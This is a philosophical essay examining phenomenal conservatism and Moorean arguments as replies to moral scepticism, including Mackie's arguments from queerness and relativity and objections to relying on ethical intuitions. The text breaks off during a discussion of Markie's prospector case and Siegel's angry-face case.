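# Phenomenal Conservatism and Moorean Shifts as Replies to Moral Scepticism

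## Moral facts and the arguments against them

Moral scepticism is a family of views on which there is no moral truth, no moral knowledge or no justified moral belief. Some moral sceptics think that nothing is right or wrong. Others allow that some acts may be wrong but think that nobody can know which. Two replies to moral scepticism start from ordinary moral conviction. Phenomenal conservatism is the principle that if something seems true to a person, that person has some justification for believing it, unless there is reason to doubt it. In a Moorean shift, named after the English philosopher G. E. Moore, one rejects a sceptical argument because an ordinary claim that conflicts with its conclusion is more credible than its premises.

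Philosophers on both sides use the claim that it is wrong to torture a child for fun, and most of the debate can be conducted with this one example. McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, examines anti-sceptical arguments that use the claim as a premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* (2002) sets out a sceptical argument that nobody is justified in believing it. The example suits both sides because it is about as obvious as moral claims get. If sceptics can cast doubt on it, they can probably cast doubt on any moral belief. Defenders of morality who cannot defend it have little hope of defending claims about euthanasia or capital punishment.

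### What it would be for the claim to be a fact

A moral fact is whatever makes a sentence like "torturing a child for fun is wrong" true. *Four Faces of Moral Realism* (Finlay, 2007) describes moral facts as involving moral properties, such as goodness, or moral entities, such as obligations and reasons. In the example, the act would have the property of being wrong. Everyone in this debate agrees that torture hurts the child and that most people abhor it. They disagree about whether the act is also wrong, and whether its wrongness makes the sentence true.

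This leaves open what wrongness is. A utilitarian might identify it with the production of unhappiness, in which case ordinary facts about suffering make the claim true. It also leaves open whether the fact would be stance-independent, meaning that it would hold whatever anyone thought or felt about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever people think but is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that. A person can know either fact, so someone who thinks that morality depends on human attitudes need not be a sceptic.

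### Two sceptical claims

In *Moral Skepticism*, Sayre-McCord sorts moral sceptics using a standard account of knowledge as justified true belief. Some sceptics, the non-cognitivists, deny that people have moral beliefs. They think that calling torture wrong expresses disapproval, which is neither true nor false. Their view concerns the meaning of moral language and is mostly outside the scope of what follows. The other sceptics accept that people have moral beliefs but deny either that any of these beliefs is true or that anyone has adequate justification for them.

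Error theory is the view that moral claims are meant to state facts but never do, because there are no moral facts. Sayre-McCord compares them to claims about the Greek gods. People once held strong, sincere beliefs about Zeus, but these were false because Zeus did not exist. Error theorists think the same of beliefs about wrongness. On the reading in Harvard University's lecture handout *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018), they are not saying that torture is permissible, because permissibility is also a moral status and they deny that anything has one. An error theorist who says that torture is "not wrong" means only that torture lacks the property of wrongness, as a dog lacks the property of being a unicorn.

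According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral scepticism, a sceptic about justification can believe as firmly as anyone else that torture is wrong, and can even believe that an independent moral reality makes it wrong, but denies that the belief is justified. Pyrrhonian sceptics, named after the ancient Greek sceptic Pyrrho, are more cautious and take no position on whether any moral belief is justified.

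The two claims need different replies because one can be true while the other is false. If there are no moral facts, there is no moral knowledge, since nobody can know what is not true. But false beliefs can be justified, so an error theorist can allow that ordinary people have been reasonable in their mistake. Showing that someone is justified in believing that torture is wrong therefore does not refute error theory, which also requires showing that at least one moral claim is true. Telling a sceptic about justification that torture is wrong is not enough either, because that sceptic may agree and still ask what entitles anyone to believe it.

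### Mackie's arguments from queerness and relativity

The philosopher J. L. Mackie introduced the term "error theory" in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), and the book contains the two best-known arguments for it. By "queerness" Mackie meant strangeness. In its simplest form the argument from queerness runs:

1. If there are moral facts, they involve something objectively prescriptive.
2. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive.
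3. So there are no moral facts.

Something is objectively prescriptive if it demands or forbids an action in its own right, whatever anyone wants. The advice "go to bed now" lapses if the person does not care about a good night's sleep, but the demand that a torturer stop still applies however much he enjoys torturing. A chess player must likewise move the bishop diagonally, whether or not she wants to. Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, notes that Mackie did not object to requirements like this one, because people create and sustain the institution of chess. He objected to requirements that would bind everyone without depending on any institution.

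To support the second premise, Mackie wrote that such values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", and that people would need an equally strange faculty to detect them. Joyce observes that the point about detection adds less than it seems to, since people would need a strange faculty only if the values were already strange. Much of the argument's force therefore comes from a view of what the world contains. Lillehammer's *The Argument from Queerness* treats the argument as several arguments, each meant to show that some supposed feature of objective value does not fit a scientific view of the world.

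The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Some critics deny that morality is committed to anything so odd, while others accept the commitment but don't find it odd. The plausibility of the premises depends on what "prescriptive" means. If it means that anyone who recognises a wrong must feel some motivation against it, the first premise looks doubtful, because a sadist could apparently know that torture is wrong and not care. If it means that everyone has a reason not to torture, whatever their desires, the first premise is easier to accept, but many people will then think that such reasons exist.

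Mackie's argument from relativity starts from observation:

1. Moral codes differ greatly between societies, and the disagreements are hard to resolve.
2. The best explanation is that people's moral views reflect their ways of life, and not that some societies perceive objective moral facts which others miss.
3. So there is good reason to believe that there are no objective moral facts.

Mackie used the example of monogamy to argue that each culture more plausibly came to approve of the way it already lived than that one discovered a truth about marriage that another missed. Critics reply either that the disagreement is shallower than it looks because the two sides share underlying principles, or that something other than the absence of moral facts explains it better. The argument is also weaker for torture than for marriage. Perhaps nobody defends torturing children for fun, so a sceptic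 would have to show that what holds for the disputed cases also holds for this one.

The argument from relativity supports only the conclusion that there are no *objective* moral facts. Getting from there to error theory requires the further claim that moral facts must be objective to exist at all. Philosophers dispute whether Mackie accepted that claim. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, points out that Mackie repeatedly denied that there are objective values but never denied that there are moral values, and concludes that Mackie took morality to be real but invented. This report follows the standard reading, on which the arguments are meant to show that there are no moral facts. Jonas Olson and Bart Streumer have since rebuilt that case with more precise premises.

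### Arguments against moral justification

Other arguments challenge the justification of moral beliefs more directly than their truth. According to the evolutionary argument, natural selection and social life gave people moral beliefs because those beliefs helped them cooperate, and would have done so whether or not the beliefs were true. Sceptics infer that we should not trust these beliefs, since their origin has nothing to do with their accuracy.

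The argument from unreliable intuitions starts from psychological findings that the framing of a question and irrelevant emotions sway many moral judgments. Sceptics argue that if people's immediate moral reactions are this unreliable, no moral belief is justified without further support.

That support is hard to find because of a regress argument that descends from the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. Suppose that the belief that torture is wrong needs support from other beliefs. If those are all non-moral, such as the belief that torture causes agony, the step to that conclusion seems to rely on an unstated moral premise, such as that causing agony for fun is wrong. That premise needs support too. The chain then goes on for ever or returns to where it began, and neither seems to justify anything. Philosophers have challenged nearly every step. Phenomenal conservatives challenge the initial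 supposition, because they hold that a person can have justification for a moral belief without inferring it from anything.

### Justification and defeaters

Justification is what entitles a person to a belief. In *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*, Kelp describes someone who bought concert tickets months ago and has checked the date two or three times. This person is justified in believing that the concert is today. The belief could still be false, because justification does not require certainty.

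Justification is prima facie when it stands unless something defeats it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of a person who puts a spoonful from a bowl labelled "sugar" in their coffee and finds that it tastes of salt. The label was a good reason to believe that the bowl held sugar until the salty taste defeated it.

A defeater is a reason that removes justification in one of two ways. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the belief is false. In another of Kelp's cases, a detective has fingerprints, DNA and a motive that all point to one suspect, then learns that witnesses and cameras place the suspect somewhere else at the time of the murder. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the source of the belief but leaves open whether the belief is true. For example, if a surface looks red and someone then mentions that a red lamp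 is shining on it, its look is no longer a reason to think it is red, although it may still be red.

Mackie's argument from queerness, if it works, is a rebutting defeater for the belief that torture is wrong, since its conclusion implies that the belief is not true. The evolutionary argument and the argument from unreliable intuitions are undercutting defeaters. The argument from relativity can serve as either, because it is evidence against moral facts and also suggests that people's moral views come from their upbringing.

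Kelp adds, as do most philosophers who write on the subject, that a misleading defeater can still remove justification. If the venue sends out a cancellation notice by mistake, the ticket-holder who reads it loses justification for expecting a concert, even though the band is going to play. This is a problem for the anti-sceptic, because a sceptical argument with a false premise might still take away the justification of someone who finds the premise plausible. Believers in morality therefore need some reason to think that their belief is still justified, and cannot simply assume that the argument contains a mistake.

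### One conditional, two directions

Error theorists and their opponents can agree on this much: if error theory is true, then torturing a child for fun is not wrong. What they do with the conditional differs. An error theorist can reason:

1. If error theory is true, torturing a child for fun is not wrong.
2. Error theory is true.
3. So torturing a child for fun is not wrong.

Logicians call this pattern *modus ponens*: accept the "if" part and infer the "then" part. An opponent can run the same conditional backwards, by *modus tollens*, denying the "then" part and inferring that the "if" part is false:

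1. If error theory is true, torturing a child for fun is not wrong.
2. Torturing a child for fun is wrong.
3. So error theory is not true.

Both arguments are valid, so their conclusions must be true if their premises are. They share a first premise and differ only in the second. The choice between the two second premises depends on which is more credible, since logic cannot settle it.

The argument for scepticism about justification also relies on a conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on moral scepticism describes the hypothesis that nothing is morally wrong and that people hold moral beliefs because of their social and evolutionary advantages. If a person is justified in believing that torture is wrong, and sees that this rules out the hypothesis, they are justified in rejecting it. Sceptics say that nobody is justified in rejecting the hypothesis, because people would have the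 same moral beliefs if it were true, and conclude that nobody is justified in believing that torture is wrong. Their opponents can start from the justified belief about torture and conclude that people are justified in rejecting the hypothesis. Others may reject the conditional, arguing that a belief can be justified even if the believer cannot rule out every far-fetched alternative.

### Two replies

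Phenomenal conservatism is the principle that if something seems true to a person, that person has some justification for believing it, provided that there are no defeaters. Torturing a child for fun seems wrong to a person who thinks about it, so by this principle that person has some justification for believing that it is wrong. Michael Huemer, the principle's main defender, applies it to sight, memory and arithmetic as much as to morality in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*. The Moorean shift is a way of answering an argument. As Sampson describes it in *Moorean Arguments Against the Error Theory*, one starts from a highly plausible everyday claim, such as that cars move, and concludes that a philosophical theory which contradicts it is false. The *modus tollens* argument about torture is a Moorean shift, and the claim that torture is wrong is its Moorean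 premise.

Someone can accept either reply without the other. A Moorean has to hold that the premise about torture is more credible than the sceptic's premises, but need not say what makes it credible, and might point to its fit with everything else people believe about cruelty. A phenomenal conservative might decide that the justification appearances provide is real but too weak to outweigh Mackie's case. The two replies also combine naturally, since phenomenal conservatism can explain why the Moorean premise has any credibility, which the Moorean then weighs against that of the sceptic's premises.

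Anyone judging a reply of either kind has to settle several questions, and the later ones depend on the earlier:

1. What does the sceptic deny, moral facts or moral justification, and from which premises?
2. Does the fact that torture seems wrong justify believing that it is wrong, and how strongly?
3. Is there any particular reason to distrust that appearance?
4. Is the claim that torture is wrong more credible than the sceptic's premises taken together?
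5. Does it beg the question to use a moral claim as a premise against someone who doubts all moral claims?
6. Is the claim as secure as the non-moral certainties that Moore relied on, such as that he had hands?
7. How much of its credibility survives a good explanation of why it would seem true even if it were false?
8. How much survives the evidence that moral intuitions conflict and shift?
9. If the reply succeeds, does it establish only that some moral claims are true, or also that they are stance-independent?

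## Starting from how things seem

Phenomenal conservatism supports the belief that torture is wrong only if appearances in general justify beliefs and moral appearances are similar enough to those involved in seeing a table or remembering breakfast.

### The principle

Huemer has worded phenomenal conservatism differently over the years. In a version from 2001, which Smithies, in *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism*, quotes, a person to whom it seems as if p "thereby has at least prima facie justification" for believing that p, where p stands for any claim. Huemer's *Moral Knowledge* (2005), a chapter of the book *Ethical Intuitionism*, has a plainer version: people can reasonably assume, other things being equal, that things are the way they appear. The most careful wording comes from Huemer's *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007). Lightly rephrased, it is:

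If it seems to a person that p, and there are no defeaters, then that person thereby has at least some justification for believing that p.

Huemer added "at least some degree of" after Michael Tooley, a critic of the principle, persuaded him to revise it. A weak and wavering appearance should not on its own entitle anyone to full belief. The 2007 version also covers every kind of justification, whereas the original covered only beliefs not inferred from other beliefs. The narrower version is enough for the claim about torture.

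The word "thereby" means that the appearance provides the justification by itself. As Moretti explains in *Seemings and Epistemic Justification*, the person does not also need to believe that their faculties are working properly or that no sceptical hypothesis is true. The principle stops the regress that Sextus Empiricus described because a chain of supporting beliefs can end in an appearance, which is not a belief and does not need justification.

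On Huemer's view, defeaters also come from appearances. A stick half under water looks bent, but it feels straight to anyone who runs a hand along it, which is a reason to reject the visual appearance.

### What an appearance is

An appearance is the state people report when they say that something seems to be so. Huemer includes appearances from perception, memory, introspection and thought. In turn, examples are its seeming to someone that there is a squirrel outside the window, that they ate cake at their last meal, that they are slightly thirsty, and that nothing can be completely red and completely blue at once.

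Appearances are distinct from beliefs, as the Müller-Lyer illusion shows. Two lines are equally long, but one looks longer because the arrowheads at its ends point inward while the other's point outward. People who measure the lines stop believing that they differ in length, but one still looks longer. Intellectual appearances can persist too. Huemer's example is the principle from early set theory that, for any condition, there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. This still seems correct to people who know that it leads to contradictions. An error theorist could likewise admit that torture seems wrong without believing that it is.

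An appearance is also not just an inclination to believe. Someone may be inclined to believe in heaven because they want to go there, even though it does not seem to them that heaven exists. And someone may know an illusion so well that they have no inclination to believe what it shows, like the psychologist Moretti imagines, who routinely tests patients with the same illusion.

These distinctions matter because beliefs should not justify themselves. Suppose a person has slightly too little evidence for a claim but believes it anyway. If believing something were a reason to believe it, the new belief would make up the shortfall, which is absurd. Huemer takes this example from the philosopher Richard Foley and argues in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that phenomenal conservatism avoids this problem as long as appearances are not beliefs.

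Most defenders of the principle think that appearances differ from imaginings and hopes in presenting their content as true. Hearing a phone ring, unlike imagining it, feels like finding out that it is ringing. Tooley and Earl Conee object that nobody has analysed this feature, so the notion is obscure. Moretti replies that people talk intelligently about many things they cannot analyse, such as knowledge.

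### How much an appearance justifies

"Some justification" can be very little. Huemer says he has more justification for believing that China exists than for believing the theory of evolution, and more for evolution than for the claim that tomorrow will be sunny. He thinks that when a belief rests directly on an appearance, obviousness is the natural measure of its prima facie justification, so the more obvious something seems, the stronger the justification. Obviousness is different from the person's confidence, which can come from stubbornness or wishful thinking.

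Huemer thinks that when appearances conflict, the stronger one should prevail. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, people trust the ruler because it seems clearer to them that measuring is accurate than that a glance is. They may also have beliefs about which methods are reliable, but those beliefs depend on how other things have seemed to them. *The problem of mutual defeat in Strong Phenomenal Conservatism* (2026) argues instead that the conflicting appearances in an optical illusion defeat each other, and that differences in their strength, number or quality cannot break the tie. It argues that only justified beliefs that do not ultimately rest on appearances can do so.

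If that is right, appearances may be one source of justification, but they are not the only one. Smithies accepts the weak version of phenomenal conservatism, that an appearance is enough to give a person some justification, and rejects the strong version, that nobody has any justification without one. Someone defending the belief that torture is wrong needs only the weak version and the claim that torture's seeming wrong is the right kind of appearance.

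### The argument from self-defeat

Huemer's best-known argument for the principle is that nobody can justifiably deny it. This argument relies on the difference between having justification for a belief and having a justified belief. Huemer imagines Henry, who knows compelling arguments for evolution but stubbornly refuses to accept them. Then a tarot reader tells him that evolution is true, and he believes it. Henry has justification for this belief, since he still knows the arguments, but the belief is unjustified because he holds it on the tarot reader's word.

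In Moretti's reconstruction, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Apart from cases such as self-deception and leaps of faith, people base their beliefs on how things seem to them.
2. A belief is justified only if the person bases it on something that is a source of justification for it.
3. So if appearances are not a source of justification, no belief is justified.
4. If phenomenal conservatism is false, appearances are not a source of justification.
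5. So if phenomenal conservatism is false, no belief is justified, including the belief that it is false.

The first premise is an empirical claim about people. Huemer grants that a cat on the couch causes someone to believe a cat is there, but it does so only by making it look that way to them. They would believe the same thing if they had the same experience and there were no cat. Even a sceptic who refuses to trust the senses relies on appearances, because the premises of the sceptical argument seem true to him.

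### Beliefs that rest on something else

Some critics reject the first premise. According to the acquaintance theory, a person is justified without inference in believing something when they are directly aware of the fact that makes it true. An appearance can be mistaken in a way that direct awareness cannot. In *Evidence Is Seemings*, Huemer says that someone who hallucinates a porcupine has the appearance of a porcupine but is not aware of one, since none is there. An acquaintance theorist might say that the theory is not self-defeating, because its defenders are directly aware of the facts it rests on.

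Huemer replies with the example from set theory. Philosophers believed the faulty principle because it seemed true, and there was no corresponding fact for them to be acquainted with. If the principle had turned out to be true, they would have believed it on the same basis. He concludes that even when such beliefs are true, people hold them because of the appearance. He allows an exception for states like pain, where the appearance of being in pain may simply be the pain.

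Conee objects that people often infer conclusions that do not seem true in themselves. A detective might infer from DNA that a suspect is guilty, even if this does not independently seem true to the detective. Huemer replies by tracing the reasoning back to its start, such as an investigator seeing a hair at the crime scene. The first premise can allow for such inferences if it covers beliefs based indirectly on appearances.

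Moretti reports a further complaint, from Michael DePaul and Peter Markie, that Huemer gives too little evidence for an empirical premise. The complaint is reasonable, since Huemer supports the premise mainly by inviting readers to reflect on examples. Still, his opponents need some other basis for their beliefs about justification itself, and it is hard to say what that basis would be for such abstract beliefs.

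### Accepting only some appearances

A more damaging reply is that only some appearances justify beliefs. The epistemologist Laurence BonJour accepts introspection and intuition as sources of justification, but not sensory experience. If a restricted view like this is right, the fourth step of the argument is false. Phenomenal conservatism would be mistaken, but the favoured appearances would still justify beliefs, perhaps including belief in the restricted view. *Huemer's Self-Defeat Argument* (2010), a blog post, quotes a version of the argument with a suitably modest conclusion, that there are justified beliefs only if appearances are "sometimes" a source of justification.

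The first of Huemer's two answers is that any extra condition must make a difference to what people believe. BonJour requires that an intuited claim seem necessary, but people believe that 1 + 2 = 3 because it seems true, and would still believe it if they had no concept of necessity. By BonJour's standard, their belief then rests on something that justifies nothing. Markie responds that a condition may have to hold without being part of what the belief rests on. Striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen, and an appearance might similarly justify a belief only in the right circumstances. This response seems good, and it considerably weakens Huemer's first answer.

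He also answers that the condition must not be arbitrary. He invents a theory on which no appearance justifies belief in its content, except the appearance that this theory is true. The theory does not defeat itself, but it gives no reason to treat that appearance differently from the rest.

Kevin McCain has proposed a less arbitrary restriction, on which appearances justify beliefs because the truth of those appearances best explains why we have them. McAllister (2026), in *Phenomenal Explanationism and Doxastic Justification*, points out that on this view a person's belief is justified only if they base it on that justification in the right way, so Huemer's question about what people base their beliefs on returns. A moral sceptic could welcome McCain's restriction and argue that the truth of moral appearances is not the best explanation of why we have them.

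A moral sceptic can hold one of the restricted views, trusting sight, memory and logic and distrusting only moral appearances. Mackie's premises have to seem true to the people who accept them, but the premises are not moral claims, so rejecting every moral appearance does not undermine them. The self-defeat argument therefore does not refute moral scepticism. At most, it requires the sceptic to identify a relevant difference between moral appearances and the others.

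### Whether the argument shows that the principle is true

Showing that the opponents of a principle are unjustified does not show that the principle is true. BonJour says that if Huemer has nothing better to offer, the result is scepticism. Huemer agrees that the self-defeat argument is not directly an argument for phenomenal conservatism, but thinks that it takes only one more premise to make it one:

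1. If phenomenal conservatism is false, no belief is justified.
2. Some belief is justified to some extent.
3. So phenomenal conservatism is true.

Huemer calls the second premise "literally the least we could assume" in any discussion. Anyone who argues for a position, even a sceptical one, is committed to thinking they have some justification for it. This works against a general sceptic who offers arguments, but not against someone who accepts only some appearances, because that person rejects the first premise.

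Moretti finds the self-defeat argument shaky and notes that other supporters of phenomenal conservatism, including Chris Tucker and William Lycan, have distanced themselves from it. Moretti prefers an argument from Matthew McGrath. Suppose something seems true to a person who has no good evidence against it and no good evidence that the appearance is unreliable. Disbelieving it would be unreasonable, and there seems to be no reason to suspend judgment either, so belief is the only reasonable attitude.

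Tucker replies that this may only be a requirement of consistency. A person who believes something for no good reason is still committed to its consequences, but is not justified in believing them. Moretti answers that new evidence affects the two cases differently. If a person learns that an appearance is as likely to be wrong as right, it is no longer reasonable for them to believe what it presents. But someone who keeps an unsupported belief after learning that it is as likely to be wrong as right is still committed to its consequences. The reasonableness in McGrath's case therefore behaves like justification.

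### Reliabilism and coherentism

The principle has two well-known rivals. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a reliable method. Huemer objects that a brain in a vat, fed experiences like a normal person's, would have mostly false beliefs about its surroundings but would not be irrational to hold them. For reliabilists, a person is justified in believing that torture is wrong only if their way of forming moral beliefs is reliable, which is what a moral sceptic doubts. Coherentism is the view that beliefs are justified by supporting one another, without any starting points that are justified independently. Huemer rejects it, but observes that moral beliefs can support one another as well as any other beliefs can, so a coherentist has no obvious reason to exclude them. A common worry about coherentism is that coherence has little connection with truth.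 Backes, Eklund and Michaelson note in *Should Moral Intuitionism Go Social?* that a perfectly consistent moral monster is easy to imagine.

### Ethical intuitions

Huemer applies phenomenal conservatism to morality by treating ethical intuitions as moral appearances. An intuition is an appearance that comes from thinking about a claim and does not depend on inference from other beliefs, or on perception, memory or introspection. An ethical intuition is an intuition about something evaluative. Huemer's examples in *Moral Knowledge* include "enjoyment is better than suffering" and that it is unjust to punish people for crimes they did not commit.

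Many moral convictions are not intuitions in this sense. Huemer doubts that anyone has an intuition that the United States should not have invaded Iraq in 2003, because that judgment depends on beliefs about casualties and weapons. The judgment also draws on intuitions, such as that it is wrong, other things being equal, to kill people. The claim about torture appears to qualify as an intuition. People have to know what torture is to understand the claim, but once they understand it, they do not normally infer it from a more general rule.

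Huemer gives two reasons to reject the suspicion that intuitions are only beliefs people already hold, or the products of such beliefs. The first is that nobody can derive a moral belief from wholly non-moral premises, so people must start with some moral beliefs that they did not infer from anything. They do not pick these at random, and the natural explanation is that they adopt them because they seem right.

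The second reason is that intuitions often conflict with people's theories or go beyond them. Huemer uses two famous cases. In one, a doctor could save five patients by killing a healthy patient and distributing his organs. In the other, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone flips a switch and diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Most people think it is wrong to kill the patient but right to flip the switch. Some philosophers believe that the right act is always the one with the best consequences, which implies that the doctor should kill. Even they admit that killing the patient seems wrong. Most people also struggle to say why the two cases differ, so they are probably not applying a theory they already held.

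Backes and colleagues are less sure that anyone can separate intuitions from moral beliefs so neatly, and suggest that intuitions may often be mere side effects of deeply held beliefs. The transplant case does not rule this out. It shows that a person can adopt a theory and still have an intuition that contradicts it, but the intuition might still come from a rule against killing that the person learned in childhood. Huemer accepts that beliefs influence intuitions to some extent, as they do perception. He only needs intuitions to be independent enough of beliefs to count for or against a moral theory.

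Intuitions also vary in credibility. In a third version of the trolley case, the side track is empty and ends in a pile of sand, and everyone agrees that one should flip the switch. That intuition is clearer than the one about sacrificing one person for five, so it provides stronger justification. Huemer also prefers intuitions that are more widely shared, simpler in content, or less open to bias. The intuition about torture does well by most of these standards, since it is clear and simple and nearly everyone has it.

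None of this requires intuitions to be infallible. Karl Popper criticised intuitionists for believing in an authoritative faculty whose results must be true, but Huemer says few if any have believed this. He treats moral intuitions in the same way as perception. A person who seems to see a glass of water is justified in believing it is there, but should think again if their hand passes straight through it.

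### Objections to relying on intuition

Critics object that an ethical intuition cannot justify anything unless we have independent reasons to think intuitions are reliable. Huemer replies that if this demand applied to all appearances, nobody could meet it. Any reason to trust the senses, memory or reasoning would have to come from one of them or from another source that needs the same support. BonJour makes the demand of perception but not of intuition. He says that making it of intuition begs the question, because anyone who does so is already refusing to take intuition seriously. Huemer thinks the same is true of perception.

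The critic may be demanding independent support only for ethical intuitions. Huemer finds this arbitrary, because nearly everyone accepts some non-moral intuitions, such as that the shortest path between two points is a straight line. *That Seems Wrong*, which recommends phenomenal conservatism as a teaching tool without defending it as true, adds that moral appearances look like a subset of intellectual appearances, and that sceptics need intellectual appearances to argue for anything.

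Fullmer (2023), in *Moral Realists and the Problem of Moral Knowledge*, answers that people can stop trusting one kind of appearance and still trust the rest. A person who learns that they have a certain form of amnesia can stop trusting their long-term memories and still trust their eyes. Someone with early Alzheimer's disease may have reason to doubt recent memories but not old ones. Fullmer is right that distrust need not spread, but in these examples the person has learned of a specific fault in their memory. A moral sceptic would need to find a comparable fault in moral intuition. Fullmer thinks there are such faults, including a special vulnerability to bias. He asks only that people trust their moral intuitions if they have no good reason to doubt them, and phenomenal conservatives already accept that condition.

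A second objection is that people cannot check their ethical intuitions without relying on other intuitions, whereas someone who doubts that a table is real can touch it. Huemer points out that people cannot check introspection, memory or induction as a whole by independent means either. Checking one belief against another also achieves nothing if neither has any justification to begin with. People can still check intuitions in a looser sense. Someone whose intuition is that abortion is wrong can ask whether others share it, and whether it fits their own reaction to Judith Jarvis Thomson's imaginary case of a person connected to a violinist who needs that person's body to survive.

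Fullmer thinks moral intuition still differs from memory and reasoning in an important way. A photograph can show that someone's memory of wearing a blue shirt yesterday is wrong, and lifting a cup can confirm a piece of reasoning about where a ball is, but no observation confirms in this way that torture is wrong. Huemer's reply does not remove this difference, since memory and logic get at least some outside support and moral intuition seems to get none. But a further argument is needed to show that appearances without outside support justify nothing. That view would also count against introspection, because people are sure that they have thoughts and feelings without having checked this by other means.

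A third objection is that if intuitions can justify moral beliefs, anyone can claim to be justified in believing anything. If Thelma can be justified without argument in believing that eating meat is wrong, Louise can equally be justified in believing that it is not. Huemer replies that claiming to have an intuition is different from having one. Eyewitnesses sometimes lie or exaggerate, but nobody infers that eyesight is worthless. If Louise really does have the opposite intuition, he accepts that she has some justification, just as someone who looked up and saw a red sky would have some justification for believing that it was red. An uncomfortable consequence is that a person to whom torture sincerely seemed permissible would also have some justification for believing that it was, unless a defeater removed it. How far phenomenal conservatives can accept that badly formed appearances justify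 beliefs is a separate question, as is the problem of disagreement among many people's intuitions.

Mackie complained that intuition would be a strange way of knowing, unlike sense perception, introspection, inference or any other familiar one. Huemer replies that this list leaves intuition out, and that one could equally call perception strange because introspection and reasoning cannot account for it. He also argues that everyone relies on intuition outside ethics. People know that nothing can be entirely red and entirely green, and not merely because they have never seen such a thing. They have never seen a green object a million miles long either, yet they can conceive of one. Logic also depends on intuition, because to reason at all, people have to recognise that some conclusions follow from their premises, and they cannot justify every such judgment by more reasoning without circularity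 or an infinite regress.

Some empiricists, who think that all substantive knowledge comes from the senses, say that claims like the one about colours are true by definition. Huemer challenges them to produce definitions of "red" and "green" from which the claim follows, and says that nobody has. If he is right, people know some non-moral things by intuition, which makes moral intuition seem less strange. Mackie could still reply that knowing about colours or logic does not require contact with anything objectively prescriptive, so the comparison does not answer his objection to moral facts themselves.

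### Where the comparison with perception is weakest

Huemer often supports a point about intuition with an example about perception, and some critics think the two are not alike enough for this to work. Smithies agrees that perceptual experiences justify beliefs, but thinks they do so because they have "presentational force", a distinctive way of presenting their content that, in his view, only perceptual experiences and perceptual memories have. Intuitions may represent something as true, but so do judgments, and a judgment cannot justify belief without needing justification itself. People say that moral claims "seem" true, but they also use the word to report what they have concluded. Smithies thinks neither ordinary language nor introspection alone can settle the dispute, and argues against Huemer by showing what goes wrong when philosophers model introspection and inference on perception.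 If he is right, the weak version of phenomenal conservatism is true but does not apply to the claim about torture.

It is also hard to say what people are aware of when they have a moral intuition. Someone who sees a cat on a mat seems to be aware of what makes their belief true. Harrison, writing about emotions, argues that there is no plausible account of this kind of awareness for evaluative claims. The same problem arises for intuitions. Someone who thinks about a child being tortured may vividly imagine the child's pain, but it is unclear what it would be for them to be aware of the wrongness in the same way.

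Backes and colleagues add that grouping moral intuitions with other intuitions may not be reassuring, because physics and biology did poorly when people based them mainly on intuition. They also suggest that moral intuition, like colour vision, may work well only in the conditions for which it evolved. In 2015, people saw a photographed dress in very different colours and could not easily settle who was right. Intuitions about responsibility may similarly become unreliable for indirect harms, such as a single flight's contribution to climate change. This is less of a worry for the claim about torture, where the harm is direct and immediate.

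The biggest gap concerns causation. In *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism*, Huemer explains the general reliability of observation by how sense organs connect people to their surroundings. The cat reflects light into the eye, which changes the brain and makes it look as if there is a cat. There is no agreed account of this kind for morality. The child's screams and other people's horror can affect an observer, but it is hard to see what the wrongness itself could add. Backes and colleagues use the name "Truth-Connection Challenge" for the problem of explaining why moral intuitions would reliably track mind-independent moral facts, and they regard it as a central problem for every form of intuitionism. John Bengson, Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau have recently argued that moral intuitions are trustworthy because they come from a well-established social practice with its own methods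 of criticism. Backes and colleagues reply that a practice such as astrology can have sober practitioners and admired exemplars and still be inaccurate.

Intuitionists can point out that numbers do not cause anyone's beliefs about arithmetic either, so if the lack of a causal connection is enough to discredit moral intuitions, it also discredits intuitions about arithmetic. They can add that people do not need to know how an appearance arises before they trust it. Small children are justified in believing what they see although they know nothing about optics, and if phenomenal conservatism applies to moral intuitions, a person can be justified in believing that torture is wrong without knowing how they came to recognise it. But this justification is only prima facie. Someone who finds good reason to think that torture would seem wrong whether or not it was wrong has an undercutting defeater,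 and intuitionists have no agreed account of how moral intuitions are connected to moral facts to offer in reply.

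## Checking whether an appearance can be trusted

Phenomenal conservatism places no condition on where an appearance comes from. If two people find the same claim equally obvious and neither has a defeater, they are equally justified in believing it, even if one has years of training and the other merely hopes the claim is true. Critics object that this lets badly formed appearances justify beliefs. The objection matters for ethics because prejudice can also make a moral claim seem obvious.

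### The prospector and the angry face

The best-known example comes from Markie's *The Mystery of Direct Perceptual Justification* (2005). An expert and a novice are panning for gold, and both look at the same gold nugget. It seems to both of them to be gold, to the expert because she has learned to recognise gold on sight, and to the novice only because he wants to find some. Phenomenal conservatism implies that both have prima facie justification for believing that it is gold. Both beliefs are true, but Markie thinks that the novice's wishful thinking should not give his belief the same standing as the expert's skill gives hers.

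Siegel (2011), in *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification*, describes Jill, who believes that Jack is angry with her, though her evidence is inconclusive and she ought to suspend judgment. When she meets Jack, her belief makes his face look angry to her, and she takes the look as further evidence. Siegel compares this to gossip. Jill tells Jack a story, and he forgets where he heard it and later tells it back to her. It would be silly for Jill to treat his report as new support for the story. Similarly, when she relies on how his face looks, she is only checking her belief against itself.

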